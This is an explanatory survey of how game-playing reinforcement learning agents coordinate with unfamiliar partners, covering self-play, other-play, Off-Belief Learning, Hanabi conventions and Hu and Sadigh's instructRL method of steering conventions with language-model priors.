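# Instructing game-playing and decision-making AI agents in human language, and how instructed behaviour carries over to new partners

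## Why reward alone does not settle how an agent plays with others

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the agent has observed so far. In a cooperative game, all the players share one reward, so how well a policy does depends on what the other players do.

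A reward for arriving safely does not determine which side of the road to drive on, because either side works equally well if everyone uses it. But a driver who learned in a country that drives on the left is a danger in one that drives on the right. Keeping left is a convention, an agreed way of choosing or reading actions that works only if both partners use it. An instruction is a human-readable text that tells an agent how to act, such as "keep left", and it can specify the convention when the reward does not.

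The usual way to train agents for multiplayer games is self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why that success does not carry over to cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who has found any equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing its policy alone) has a guaranteed worst-case result against every opponent. A cooperative game offers no such guarantee, because a partner who follows a different equilibrium can ruin the result for both. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) adds that competing copies keep generating new experience by exploiting each other's weaknesses, while cooperating copies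 have no incentive to try another way of playing once they have found one that works.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game simple enough to work out by hand. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each must pull one without talking to the other. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are unmarked, so the strangers can only pick at random, and they earn 0.1 points on average.

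Now suppose that a match on one of the levers pays 0.9 instead of 1, while the other nine still look alike. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both pull the odd lever, they earn 0.9 every time. The odd lever would remain the better choice for strangers at any payoff above one ninth of a point, because there is only one of it.

Self-play never finds this answer. Two copies that train together can drift towards the same 1-point lever, and switching to the odd lever would then lower their score. In the experiment, self-play agents had the higher training score, earning the full point with themselves, but they were the worse partners because they failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs.

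The argument assumes that the players share no names or landmarks for the levers. If one lever were painted red, two people would probably both choose it, which game theorists call a focal point. Hu and colleagues (2020) exclude labels on purpose, to see how far players can coordinate using only the structure of the game. An instruction such as "Pull the third lever from the left" reintroduces a label, and the players would earn the full point if both followed it.

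Cross-play means testing separately trained or built agents together. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a separately built partner at the first meeting, where the agents' makers may have agreed on a general training method but not on a strategy. Ad hoc teamwork is more demanding because the unfamiliar partner may be human or built by any method. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field to create an agent that can cooperate with many types of teammates without coordinating beforehand. Stone (2010), in the slides for that paper, contrasts this with teams that practise together or settle their plans in a "locker room agreement".

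Researchers often report cross-play scores without distinguishing these settings. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) point out that most such scores come from pairing agents trained by the same method, and they argue for a separate score with partners trained by other methods. They cite experiments by Siu and colleagues in which human players strongly disliked an agent with one of the best same-method scores and preferred a teammate that had not been optimised for cross-play.

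### One hint, two meanings

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards.

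On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared hint tokens and identifies every card of a chosen colour or rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. A played card joins its stack if it comes next in order; if not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero under the published rules, although some researchers count the cards stacked up to that point. Otherwise the game ends when all five stacks are complete, or when the deck runs out and everyone has had one last turn.

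Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to convey both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards it needs. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning.

Suppose the green stack stands at 1 and Ben gives Ann a hint that points out the only green card in her hand. Ann learned the game among people for whom a colour hint means "play this", so she plays the card. Ben learned among people for whom it means "keep this". The card is a green 4, and the only other green 4 is already in the discard pile. The team loses a life, and the green stack can now never pass 3, which puts two points out of reach. If the card had been a green 2, and Ben had meant "play" but Ann had understood "keep", they would have wasted a token and a turn. Either convention works well among people who share it, and neither leads to a higher final score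 than the other.

People do rely on such readings. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the exact chance that each played card would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. In 425 games between people on a public website, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than that calculation predicted. The measure captures more than conventions, because a partner who merely prefers to hint playable cards will also produce a gap. The website's community also publishes a system of conventions, so its players probably show a larger gap than most.

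In the games with AI partners, people took similar risks with all three agents. Based on the literal content of the hints alone, 38 to 41 percent of their plays should have failed. The actual failure rate was 14.4 percent with the best partner and 34.4 percent with an agent that chose its hints without reasoning about intent. People read extra meaning into the hints in both cases, but whether the hints carried any depended on the partner.

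Agents from self-play form stranger habits than Ann's or Ben's. Hu and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents, with different network designs and random starting points, using a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another.

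That collapse is specific to a particular method and is not inevitable in self-play. When the researchers also had the agents predict whether each of their own cards was playable, the cross-play score rose to 17.65 with no loss in self-play. However, the agents' own training scores would not have shown that the original method led to poor cross-play.

### Meeting new partners without instructions

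Hu and colleagues (2020) propose a remedy called other-play, which uses the symmetries of a game. These are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi. In every training game, each copy of the agent gets its own random relabelling of the colours, so one copy may see green where the other sees white. A private rule such as "green means discard your first card" then fails during training, and the agent does not keep it.

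Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected total reward for a pair of policies. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. In the lever game, a relabelling can turn any 1-point lever into any other 1-point lever, but none changes the odd lever, so other-play agents pull that one.

In Hanabi, other-play raised cross-play scores from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 for agents with the extra prediction task. The researchers then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Counting cards stacked before a loss, they averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the researchers matched the decks, and the other-play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons, with two ties. The self-play agent did poorly with people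 even though it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

Other-play also has limitations. Someone must specify the game's symmetries, and *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of a cooperative cooking game, notes that these change from one kitchen layout to the next. Other-play also does not rule out conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a two-stage lever game in which other-play leaves several distinct classes of policy tied for best. Two designers who both use other-play can end up with policies from different classes unless they also share a rule for breaking ties.

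*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how an agent interprets its partner's moves. It trains the agent to act as if a random player had made every past move, while assuming that all future moves will follow the policy it is now learning. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about why the player chose it, so the agent takes "this card is green" to mean only that the card is green. The assumption about future moves means the agent still learns to give hints that a sensible partner can act on. For games in which players take turns, the researchers prove that the starting policy and the randomness setting determine a single trained policy. Two teams that use the same starting policy and setting should therefore arrive at the same agent, up to training noise.

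The smallest test in "Off-Belief Learning" is a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward. Agents trained by self-play use the light, but "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others, so pairs from different runs score +10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Agents trained with off-belief learning remove the barrier and score 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

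In Hanabi, the first level of Off-Belief Learning scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play without any conventions. Researchers can also stack levels, so that each higher-level agent interprets past moves as if an agent one level below had made them. The fourth level scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. The agents scored lower with other kinds of partners. With a bot that imitates human games, the fourth level scored 16.76, compared with 8.55 for other-play. With a bot whose conventions rely on rank hints, the score peaked at the second level and fell to 14.46 by the fourth. Lucas and Allen also found that Off-Belief agents can do badly with partners trained by other methods. They argue persuasively that learning a unique policy helps only if the partner has learned it too.

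Other researchers train an agent with many partners. In fictitious co-play, they train a pool of agents separately and keep copies from several stages of training, so that the pool includes both weak and strong players. They then train another agent to do well with the whole pool. This procedure does not guarantee that the pool contains different styles of play, so Lucas and Allen reward variety directly. In their method, Any-Play, one agent receives a random code and must play in a style that reveals it, while its partner learns to recognise the style and respond to it. Any-Play did better than the other methods they compared when paired with partners trained by different methods.

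In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) raise a good objection to training an agent with a pool of partners. The pool helps only if it includes behaviour close to what people prefer, which is hard to produce. Even then, the agent must take time to work out which partner it has met, while a human partner is adjusting to the agent.

Jha and colleagues train an agent with a copy of itself and vary the surroundings instead of the partner. They use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. Because the kitchen is new every time, the agent can't rely on a memorised sequence of steps, as it could in a single kitchen. It has to learn the task itself, along with habits such as keeping out of the other cook's way.

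Agents trained with fictitious co-play and with E3T, the strongest single-kitchen method, scored zero on 100 unfamiliar kitchens. The researchers also tested their own agents with 80 people in two kitchens those agents had never seen. Their agents scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, both of which had trained in those two kitchens. The human players nonetheless rated the researchers' agents the best partners, and those agents bumped into people least.

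### What an instruction adds

Other-play and Off-Belief Learning remove conventions that a stranger could not guess, and varied training makes an agent more tolerant of whatever it meets. None of these methods lets the partner say what they want.

Caution lowers scores in the small games. Strangers at the levers settle for 0.9 when 1 was available, and Alice gives up 5 points to convey what she could have conveyed with a light at no loss. In Hanabi, the first Off-Belief level scores about three points below the best self-play results. Higher levels recover most of that, but only with partners trained in the same way. Stating a convention in a sentence beforehand recovers the lost points.

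Hu and Sadigh build on the observations that people find a policy easier to work with when they can sum it up in words, and that people who have to cooperate generally talk about how. An instruction steers the agent towards one of many equally rewarded policies, and it also lets the partner know which one. Ann would have kept her green 4 if she had known how Ben uses colour hints, even if Ben had played no differently.

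The most direct form of instruction is a standing one that describes a whole strategy and is set before play. It can shape the agent's training, as in Hu and Sadigh's method instructRL, or it can be part of the prompt for a language model that has not been trained on the game.

A more general approach is to give agents a shared text of principles, which advises them on how to act when they do not know their partner's conventions and names no convention for any particular game. Developers who build agents separately can all adopt the same text within the rules of zero-shot coordination, because they agree on a method and leave the strategy open. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tries this with language models, which otherwise fail to coordinate even in the cat and dog example.

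A person gives commands during play to request a particular behaviour, such as fetching a plate. This lets them redirect the agent partway through, provided that training for reward has not changed which behaviour the agent associates with each command.

Robot soccer tried something similar from 2001, when the simulation league of RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, began holding a contest for coach programs. A coach saw the whole field but could send only one message every 30 seconds, to players that other research groups had often written. Coaches and players shared a standard language, CLang, which UT Austin's *CLang* page says needed clear semantics to prevent misinterpretation. Kuhlmann and Stone, in *Coaching a Learning Soccer Agent in the RoboCup Simulator*, give a typical rule: if our player 7 has the ball, then he should pass to player 8 or 9. Even in a shared language,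 the same advice did not work for every team. Riley, Veloso and Kaminka, in *An Empirical Study of Coaching*, sent the same formation to two teams facing the same opponent, and it helped one team and hurt the other. *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) criticises the first contest's language for lacking tactics and formations, and reports that most participants thought the results somewhat random. Kuhlmann and Stone put more weight on the players, noting that the early teams already played coherently and that the best result with a coach was worse than the result without advice. For 2003 the organisers assembled a team from three universities' players with little strategy of their own, and coaching helped. Kuhlmann, Stone and Lallinger (2005), in *The UT Austin Villa 2003 Champion Simulator Coach*, report that their winning coach's learned advice turned an average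 loss by 4.1 goals into an average win by 1.7 against one opponent. But they ran that experiment with players from their own laboratory, which is an easier test than coaching another group's players.

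## The instructRL method, which turns one sentence into a training signal

The RoboCup coaches advised players whose programmers had already settled most of their behaviour. Hu and Sadigh's instructRL uses advice during training instead. A person writes a short instruction, and a language model estimates which actions fit it. Reinforcement learning then favours those actions when several options would earn nearly the same reward in the game.

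Researchers had already used a similar pull to keep agents close to human play in StarCraft and Diplomacy. They trained a policy to imitate a huge collection of human games and kept the learning agent close to that policy. Few games have such records, so InstructRL instead uses a language model, which can estimate what someone following a given sentence would do because it was trained on ordinary text.

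### From a sentence to a prior policy

The person writes the instruction once, before training, and gives no feedback while the agent learns. The language model can connect the instruction to the game only through text, so the situation and the possible moves must also be described in words. A small program written for the game does this, turning the agent's observations into a sentence such as "Alice said 1" and each action into a phrase such as "hint color to my partner".

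For every action, the language model receives the instruction, the observation and the action's description, and the program converts its output into a score. Hu and Sadigh score actions in two ways. If the descriptions all have the same form, such as single digits, the score reflects how likely the model is to continue the text with that description. For more varied actions, the prompt includes a question about whether the agent should take the action, and the score is 1 if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise.

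A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(β · score(a)) / Σ exp(β · score(b))

The sum runs over all legal actions b, and β sets how much a difference in score matters. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, while a large β puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring action. The result, p, is the prior policy, a rough set of action probabilities that training pulls the agent towards. It does not have to play well by itself. Hu and Sadigh note that even the largest language models of the time could not play Hanabi at a human level.

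### Two ways to apply the prior

The version called InstructQ builds on Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, Q(τ, a), of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a after the history τ. Normally it picks the action with the highest estimate. InstructQ instead picks the action that maximises

Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a | τ)

where λ is the weight of the prior. With λ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. During training the agent also makes some random moves in order to explore. After each move, it adjusts its estimate towards

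r + γ Q(τ′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, γ discounts later rewards, τ′ is the new history, and a′ is the action that maximises Q + λ log p given τ′. The prior helps to choose a′, but the formula adds only the Q value of a′, without the bonus. Q therefore remains an estimate of the game's own reward, and the bonuses do not accumulate over turns.

InstructPPO builds on Proximal Policy Optimization, a method that adjusts the action probabilities directly. It measures how far the agent's policy π has moved from the prior using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

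KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

This is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on actions that p rates as unlikely. Training maximises the expected total reward minus a penalty:

J = E[R] − λ KL(π‖p)

Hu and Sadigh print this objective with a plus sign, which would reward the agent for moving away from the prior. Their loss function correctly penalises that movement, because it adds the term to a loss that training minimises.

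A result in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two versions are closely related. For a fixed set of Q values, the policy that maximises expected Q minus λ times the KL divergence gives each action a probability proportional to p(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The logarithm of that probability, multiplied by λ, is Q(a) + λ log p(a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. InstructQ therefore picks this policy's most probable action, except when it is exploring. The KL penalty, by contrast, keeps some randomness in the policy.

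### How much an approved action gains

With scores of 1 and 0, it is easy to work out how strongly the prior pulls. Suppose the language model approves k of the n legal actions. The denominator of the softmax is then Z = k · exp(β) + (n − k), whichever action is being considered. InstructQ adds the following amounts to the Q values:

- approved action: λ log p = λβ − λ log Z
- any other action: λ log p = −λ log Z

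The difference is exactly λβ, regardless of how many actions there are or how many the model approves. If the model approves all or none of them, the prior does not affect the choice.

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh started InstructQ with λ = 0.15 and β = 1, so an approved action gained 0.15 points of expected return. Suppose the agent values playing a hinted card at 18.0 and discarding at 18.1. The bonus raises the value of playing to 18.15, so the agent plays the card. If discarding were worth 18.2, it would discard. The bonus can decide between strategies of nearly equal value, but it can't override a much better move. Hu and Sadigh also halved λ after every 50,000 batches of games, out of 250,000, so the bonus was below 0.01 in the last stage.

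Such a small bonus can still determine a whole strategy, because a convention becomes more valuable as partners adopt it. Suppose colour hints and rank hints start out equally useful, and the bonus makes one copy of the agent slightly more likely to play cards after a colour hint. Its partner then does better by using colour hints for playable cards, which makes playing the hinted cards more valuable. Eventually the convention has higher Q values even without the bonus. The bonus has to be applied while the strategy is still forming. When Hu and Sadigh added the prior to a Hanabi agent that had finished training, the agent coordinated hardly any better with instructed partners.

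Scoring actions as 1 or 0 also removes arbitrary differences in the language model's probabilities. In one case, the partner had pointed out that the cards at positions A and C were 1s. The model gave "yes" a probability of 4 percent for playing the card at position B and less than 0.01 percent for some other cards, although the instruction recommended none of them. If the scores had been the logarithms of those probabilities, this difference would have been about 0.9 points at λ = 0.15, six times the bonus for an approved action.

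### Say-Select, worked through

Hu and Sadigh designed a small game, Say-Select, in which many strategies are equally good but few would seem natural to a person. Alice and Bob have five balls in front of them. A random number of the balls are worth +1 point and the rest −1. Only Alice can see the values. On each turn Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. The team receives the ball's value, and the ball goes back on the table, now worth −1.

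Suppose balls 1 and 5 are worth +1. Alice says 1, and Bob takes ball 1. Alice says 5, and Bob takes ball 5. Taking any ball would now lose them a point, so Alice says 5 again and Bob quits. They finish with 2 points, the most they could have earned.

The reward does not favour this way of playing, because a pair can do equally well with any of the 120 ways to match five numbers with five balls, as long as both players know which one they are using. Alice also has to tell Bob when to stop. If each number already stands for a ball, she needs a combination of numbers to do this, which is why Bob sees her last two numbers. When Hu and Sadigh trained Alice and Bob with ordinary Q-learning, Bob learned different, arbitrary-looking responses to the same pairs of numbers in different runs. The policies they show were all optimal in self-play, but a person would have had to learn each one from scratch.

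Hu and Sadigh then trained Bob with InstructQ and the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". Alice still learned by ordinary Q-learning, without the instruction. Bob's prompt contained the instruction and Alice's latest number, and ended with "So I should select". GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, scored six possible continuations, with the digits 1 to 5 standing for the balls and 0 for quitting. The five possible messages and six actions required only 30 scores. Hu and Sadigh used the model's graded scores here instead of 1 and 0, with β = 1 and λ = 0.25.

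All 10 training runs learned the intuitive strategy. Alice names a ball worth +1 if there is one, and otherwise repeats her last number. Bob takes the ball she names, but quits if she says the same number twice in a row. The instruction also shaped Alice's behaviour, because once Bob tended to take the ball she named, she earned the most by naming good balls.

Bob learns when to quit from the reward, because the instruction does not mention quitting and the prior could not have taught him when to do it. The prompt includes only Alice's latest number, so after a 3 the language model's scores are the same whether she said 1 or 3 before that. Bob's Q values do distinguish the two cases, because the learner's input includes both numbers. If Alice says 3 and Bob takes ball 3, that ball is then worth −1. Taking it again after a second 3 would lose a point, while quitting would lose nothing, so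 Bob learns to quit. Alice can therefore end the game by repeating her last number when no good ball is left, since a new number would send Bob to a ball that loses a point.

Bob has to learn this even though the prior favours the repeated number. With no good balls left, quitting is worth one point more than taking the ball. At λ = 0.25, the prior could outweigh that point only if the language model rated "3" more than about 55 times as likely as "0", since 0.25 × log 55 is about 1. At λ = 1, a ratio of about 2.7 would have been enough, and Bob might have followed the instruction even though it lowered the score. λ has to be large enough to select a code for the balls, but small enough for the reward to make up for what the instruction leaves out.

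### What a person still has to write

InstructRL needs a verbal description of every action. A card game move is easy to describe, for example as "discard my card at position B", but Hu and Sadigh acknowledge that this is hard for continuous changes in a robot arm's joint angles.

A programmer also has to write the code that turns observations into text. Simple rules are enough for a board or card game, while a robot might need a model that captions camera images, which Hu and Sadigh leave for future work. The programmer's choices limit what an instruction can refer to. In Say-Select, "quit if your partner repeats a number" would have been a sensible instruction, but the prior could not have applied it because the prompt never included the earlier number.

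The instruction also stays the same throughout training, so a person who changes their mind needs a newly trained agent. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to instruct a team of agents after training. The researchers used a language model to turn an operator's instruction into weights on different parts of the reward, then tried ten instructions on the trained policy. The weights differed, but the agents behaved identically, with a success rate of 0.85 and a collision rate of 0.22. The policy did not observe the instruction, so the instruction could not affect its choice of action. The researchers then continued training for 5,000 episodes under each of three contrasting instructions, and performance collapsed in all three.

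That experiment does not rule out instructing an agent that has already had some training. Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi agents also started from a trained policy, and they learned to follow their instructions without a collapse. But their method left the game's reward unchanged and added only a small preference among actions, whereas the reward weights in that experiment changed the goal.

### Priors that speed up learning

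Later researchers have mostly used language-model priors to make learning faster. Yan and colleagues trained single agents on games with a finite list of actions described in text. They relied on the language model's general knowledge of the task and gave no instruction about style. In one of their methods, the model proposes five actions and the agent chooses among them using its Q values. In a text version of Overcooked, an agent with this kind of prior usually learned to deliver a salad from about 1,000 steps of recorded play, while the same learning method without the prior still failed with 12,000. However, an agent limited to the model's proposals can't take other legal actions, while InstructQ leaves them all available.

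*How Can LLM Guide RL?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for such savings. It proves, for a related method, that the number of samples needed to get close to the best policy grows in proportion to the KL divergence between that policy and the language model's. If a game has many best policies, an instruction that brings the language model's policy close to one of them could therefore shorten training as well as determine which convention the agents learn. Hu and Sadigh did not set out to test this, since they chose games in which finding a good policy was not the main difficulty.

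Querying a language model about every situation can be expensive. Hu and Sadigh's descriptions took so few forms that they could compute all the Hanabi scores before training, and their bill for the whole project was about $200. *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (2025) describes a system that made 74 percent fewer queries by storing and reusing the model's answers. *PriorZero* (2026) uses the prior only at the starting point of each search through possible moves, and alternates this with further training of the language model. This method may produce a stronger player, but a fixed prior seems safer for choosing a convention, because it prevents training for reward from gradually changing how the model interprets the instruction.

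### Robots, repeated advice and written partners

According to *LaGO* (2026), language-model priors of this kind still work only with actions that are text or come from a coarse list. *LaGO*'s own method guides learning with the language model's internal representations, which avoids the need for text, but a person can't read the guidance.

*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) handles continuous actions while keeping the guidance readable. A user describes a task for a group of robots, and a language model writes the prior policy as Python code. In the main test, 30 simulated robots had to arrange themselves evenly inside a shape, such as a letter, without colliding. The generated code combined a force pulling each robot into the shape, one pushing it away from its neighbours, and one matching its movement to theirs. The language model also wrote a reward function, which gave 1 point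 when a robot had met all the goals and 0 otherwise.

Training then maximises Q − α(a − a_prior)², where a is the learner's action and a_prior is the action computed by the code. This is equivalent to InstructQ's rule with a bell-curve prior centred on a_prior. The logarithm of the prior's probability falls with the square of the distance from the centre, so λ log p becomes a squared penalty plus a constant. The language model writes a formula for the movements once and the robots run it at every step, so no one has to describe each movement in words.

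Zhu and colleagues report that the prior improved sample efficiency by an average of 185.9 percent. This figure is the number of training episodes needed without the prior divided by the number needed with it, so training was a little less than twice as fast. For the letter R, training took 720 episodes with the prior instead of 1,360. The resulting robots covered the shapes about as well as robots using a carefully hand-designed controller.

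The method still requires translation work, because Zhu and colleagues had to supply guiding questions and basic functions that the generated code could call. With both, the language model produced correct code in 68.5 percent of 200 attempts. The rate fell to 40 percent without the guiding questions and to 2.5 percent without the basic functions. The experiment shows that an instruction can guide continuous movement. It does not show that an instruction makes a convention easier for others to follow, because Zhu and colleagues did not test the robots with unfamiliar partners.

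InstructRL uses a single instruction, whereas *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (Siedler and Gemp, 2025) studies repeated advice. Three simulated aeroplanes learn to fight a wildfire while a controller issues strategies in ordinary language. A language model converts each strategy into target locations, and the aeroplanes fly there, whatever their own policy would have done, until the task ends or 300 steps have passed. Their experience during these periods goes into the same training data as the rest. InstructQ, by contrast, lets a large enough difference in reward override the instruction.

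In the experiments, another language model played the human adviser. With one of the two language models that Siedler and Gemp used to interpret the advice, the average reward was 238 without advice, 372 with free-form strategies, and 438 with a fixed rule that sent the aeroplanes to their nearest fires. Siedler and Gemp still consider free-form advice stronger than the fixed rule overall.

Instructions can also describe the partners an agent trains with. Hu and Sadigh suggested that instructRL could produce a varied pool of partners, since different sentences lead to different strategies. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a pool differently. A language model writes many descriptions of how someone might play, such as a cook who specialises in bringing onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then writes a program for each selected description and revises the program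 until its behaviour matches the description or the attempts run out. An agent then trains with all the programs.

For comparison, Teiletche and colleagues also used the language model to turn the same descriptions into reward functions and trained partners on them. In an automatic check of recorded play, the programs matched their descriptions 66 percent of the time, and the reward-trained partners 43 percent. A partner trained on a reward written from a sentence can still earn that reward by behaving in ways the sentence doesn't describe.

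The agents trained with the programs had the highest average scores in four games with new partners that people had programmed by hand. In Overcooked, they averaged 31.2 with the partner that suited them least, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method and zero for self-play, though the result varied widely between training runs. Agents trained with only one or two kinds of partner failed completely with at least one new partner, while those trained with three or more kinds did much better in the worst case. Teiletche and colleagues did not test their agents with people and say that such a study is still needed.

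## Agents trained on written strategies in Hanabi, and how they play with people

Most people would guess the same code in Say-Select, but Hanabi has at least two strategies that experienced players would accept. Hu and Sadigh therefore used Hanabi to test whether their method could produce either strategy on request. They also tested whether people play better with an agent after reading its instruction.

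The two strategies use colour and rank hints for different purposes. Experienced players commonly use colour hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to keep, but the reverse works equally well. Ann and Ben misunderstood each other over the green 4 because they had never agreed on which convention to use.

### Two instructions and 3,852 questions

Hu and Sadigh wrote the colour instruction in the first person. If the partner tells the agent the colour of some of the agent's cards, the agent should play "those specific cards". If the partner does anything else, such as discarding or giving a rank hint, the agent may give a colour hint. The rank instruction is the same text with "color" and "rank" swapped. Neither instruction mentions keeping cards, so the agent has to learn that half of the strategy from the reward, much as Bob had to learn when to quit.

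The language model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the instruction, the partner's last action and a yes-or-no question about one possible move, such as whether to play the card at position A. The prompt labelled the positions with letters because numbers could have been confused with card ranks.

Hu and Sadigh described only the partner's last action to the language model, because they considered a full description of the Hanabi position, including the partner's hand, the stacks, the discards and every earlier hint, too much for it. There are 321 possible descriptions: one for the start of the game, five for discards, five for plays and 310 for hints. A hint names one of five colours or five ranks and can point to any of 31 combinations of the five cards. The agent's own moves need only 12 phrases, because all colour hints share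 one phrase and all rank hints share another. Pairing each description with each phrase gives 3,852 questions for each instruction, few enough to ask them all before training.

This simplification limits what the instruction can influence. After a green hint, the prior favours playing the green card whether it is a 2 that fits the stack or a 4 that doesn't. When the prior favours giving a colour hint, it doesn't favour any particular colour. If the agent waits a turn before playing a hinted card, the next prompt no longer mentions the hint. The agent has to learn the rest from the reward.

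The language model's answers to all 3,852 questions matched a simple hand-written rule, so a few lines of code could have replaced the model. Under the rule for the colour instruction, the approved actions are playing the hinted cards after a colour hint and giving a colour hint after anything else. The experiment is good evidence that a crude prior can select a convention, but it provides little evidence about how complicated an instruction the method could handle.

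Language models have since become much better at Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the strongest reasoning models averaged more than 15 points in one set-up, while experienced people and specialist agents consistently scored above 20. A prior from a newer model could probably use much more than the partner's last action.

### Starting without conventions

Hu and Sadigh started from a first-level Off-Belief Learning policy, which relies almost entirely on the literal content of hints, and trained it further instead of training agents from scratch. Hu and colleagues, who developed Off-Belief Learning, had noticed that such an agent sometimes hints at the colour of a playable card first and sometimes at its rank. The next level of training builds conventions on these tendencies. Both the colour and rank strategies were therefore still available when Hu and Sadigh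 introduced the instruction. Starting from this policy also saved computing time and led separate training runs to nearly the same result.

InstructQ halved λ, the weight of the prior, after every 50,000 batches of 128 games, so the instruction had almost no direct influence by the end of the 32 million training games.

InstructPPO lowered λ more gradually, from 0.05 to 0.01 over the first 250,000 batches. It then trained for another 500,000 batches at 0.01, so the instruction still had a small influence when training ended.

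### Equal scores, different hints

Hu and Sadigh trained three agents with each method and tested them with themselves and with one another:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no instruction | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, colour | 23.78 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 | 23.78 |
| PPO, no instruction | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| InstructPPO, colour | 24.25 | 24.23 |
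| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 |

Following an instruction lowered self-play scores by less than 0.2 points. But the high cross-play scores are not evidence that the instructions helped, because agents without instructions coordinated just as well. The agents probably coordinated well because they all started from the same policy. This is also why their scores are so far above the 2.52 points that separately trained self-play agents averaged in the earlier experiment.

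Agents trained by different methods scored lower when paired. The uninstructed Q-learning agent averaged 21.86 with the colour agents and 21.13 with the rank agents, two to three points less than the instructed agents scored with partners trained on the same instruction.

To see whether the agents followed their instructions, Hu and Sadigh recorded which action followed which in 1,000 self-play games. The uninstructed Q-learning agent used both colour and rank hints to mark playable cards, while the instructed agents strongly favoured the type named in their instruction. Because this did not prove that the agents were playing the hinted cards, the researchers also checked what a player knew about each card it played. Every agent knew something about at least 98 percent of these cards, and the instructed agents relied much more on the type of information named in their instruction.

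The agents also mostly hinted at and played the newest card in a hand, a habit that a person could not have learned from the instructions. This may not be a convention, since a partner has already had chances to hint at the older cards.

Later work suggests that a change of convention may lower the score so little because Hanabi offers several ways to convey the same thing, so an agent can give up one of them without losing much. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, blocked certain kinds of play by a fifth-level Off-Belief agent. Blocking one kind that relied heavily on conventions lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because the agent partly made up for it in other situations. Blocking several kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking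 each kind separately added up to 0.77.

Fukushima and Puphal also applied Fukushima and colleagues' convention-gap measure to the two types of hint. When people played a card immediately after a colour hint pointed to it, they failed 41 percentage points less often than the literal hints and the visible cards would predict. After a rank hint, they failed 20 points less often than predicted. The colour instruction is therefore closer to what these players already do, although they also get useful information from rank hints.

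In about 4 percent of their plays, people played a card right after their partner had hinted at a different one. The failure rate for these plays was 61 percentage points lower than predicted after a colour hint and 41 points lower after a rank hint. No level of Off-Belief agent showed a difference nearly as large. Neither of Hu and Sadigh's instructions covers this habit, so someone who plays this way with their agents may read a hint as a signal to play another card when it isn't one, even after reading the instruction.

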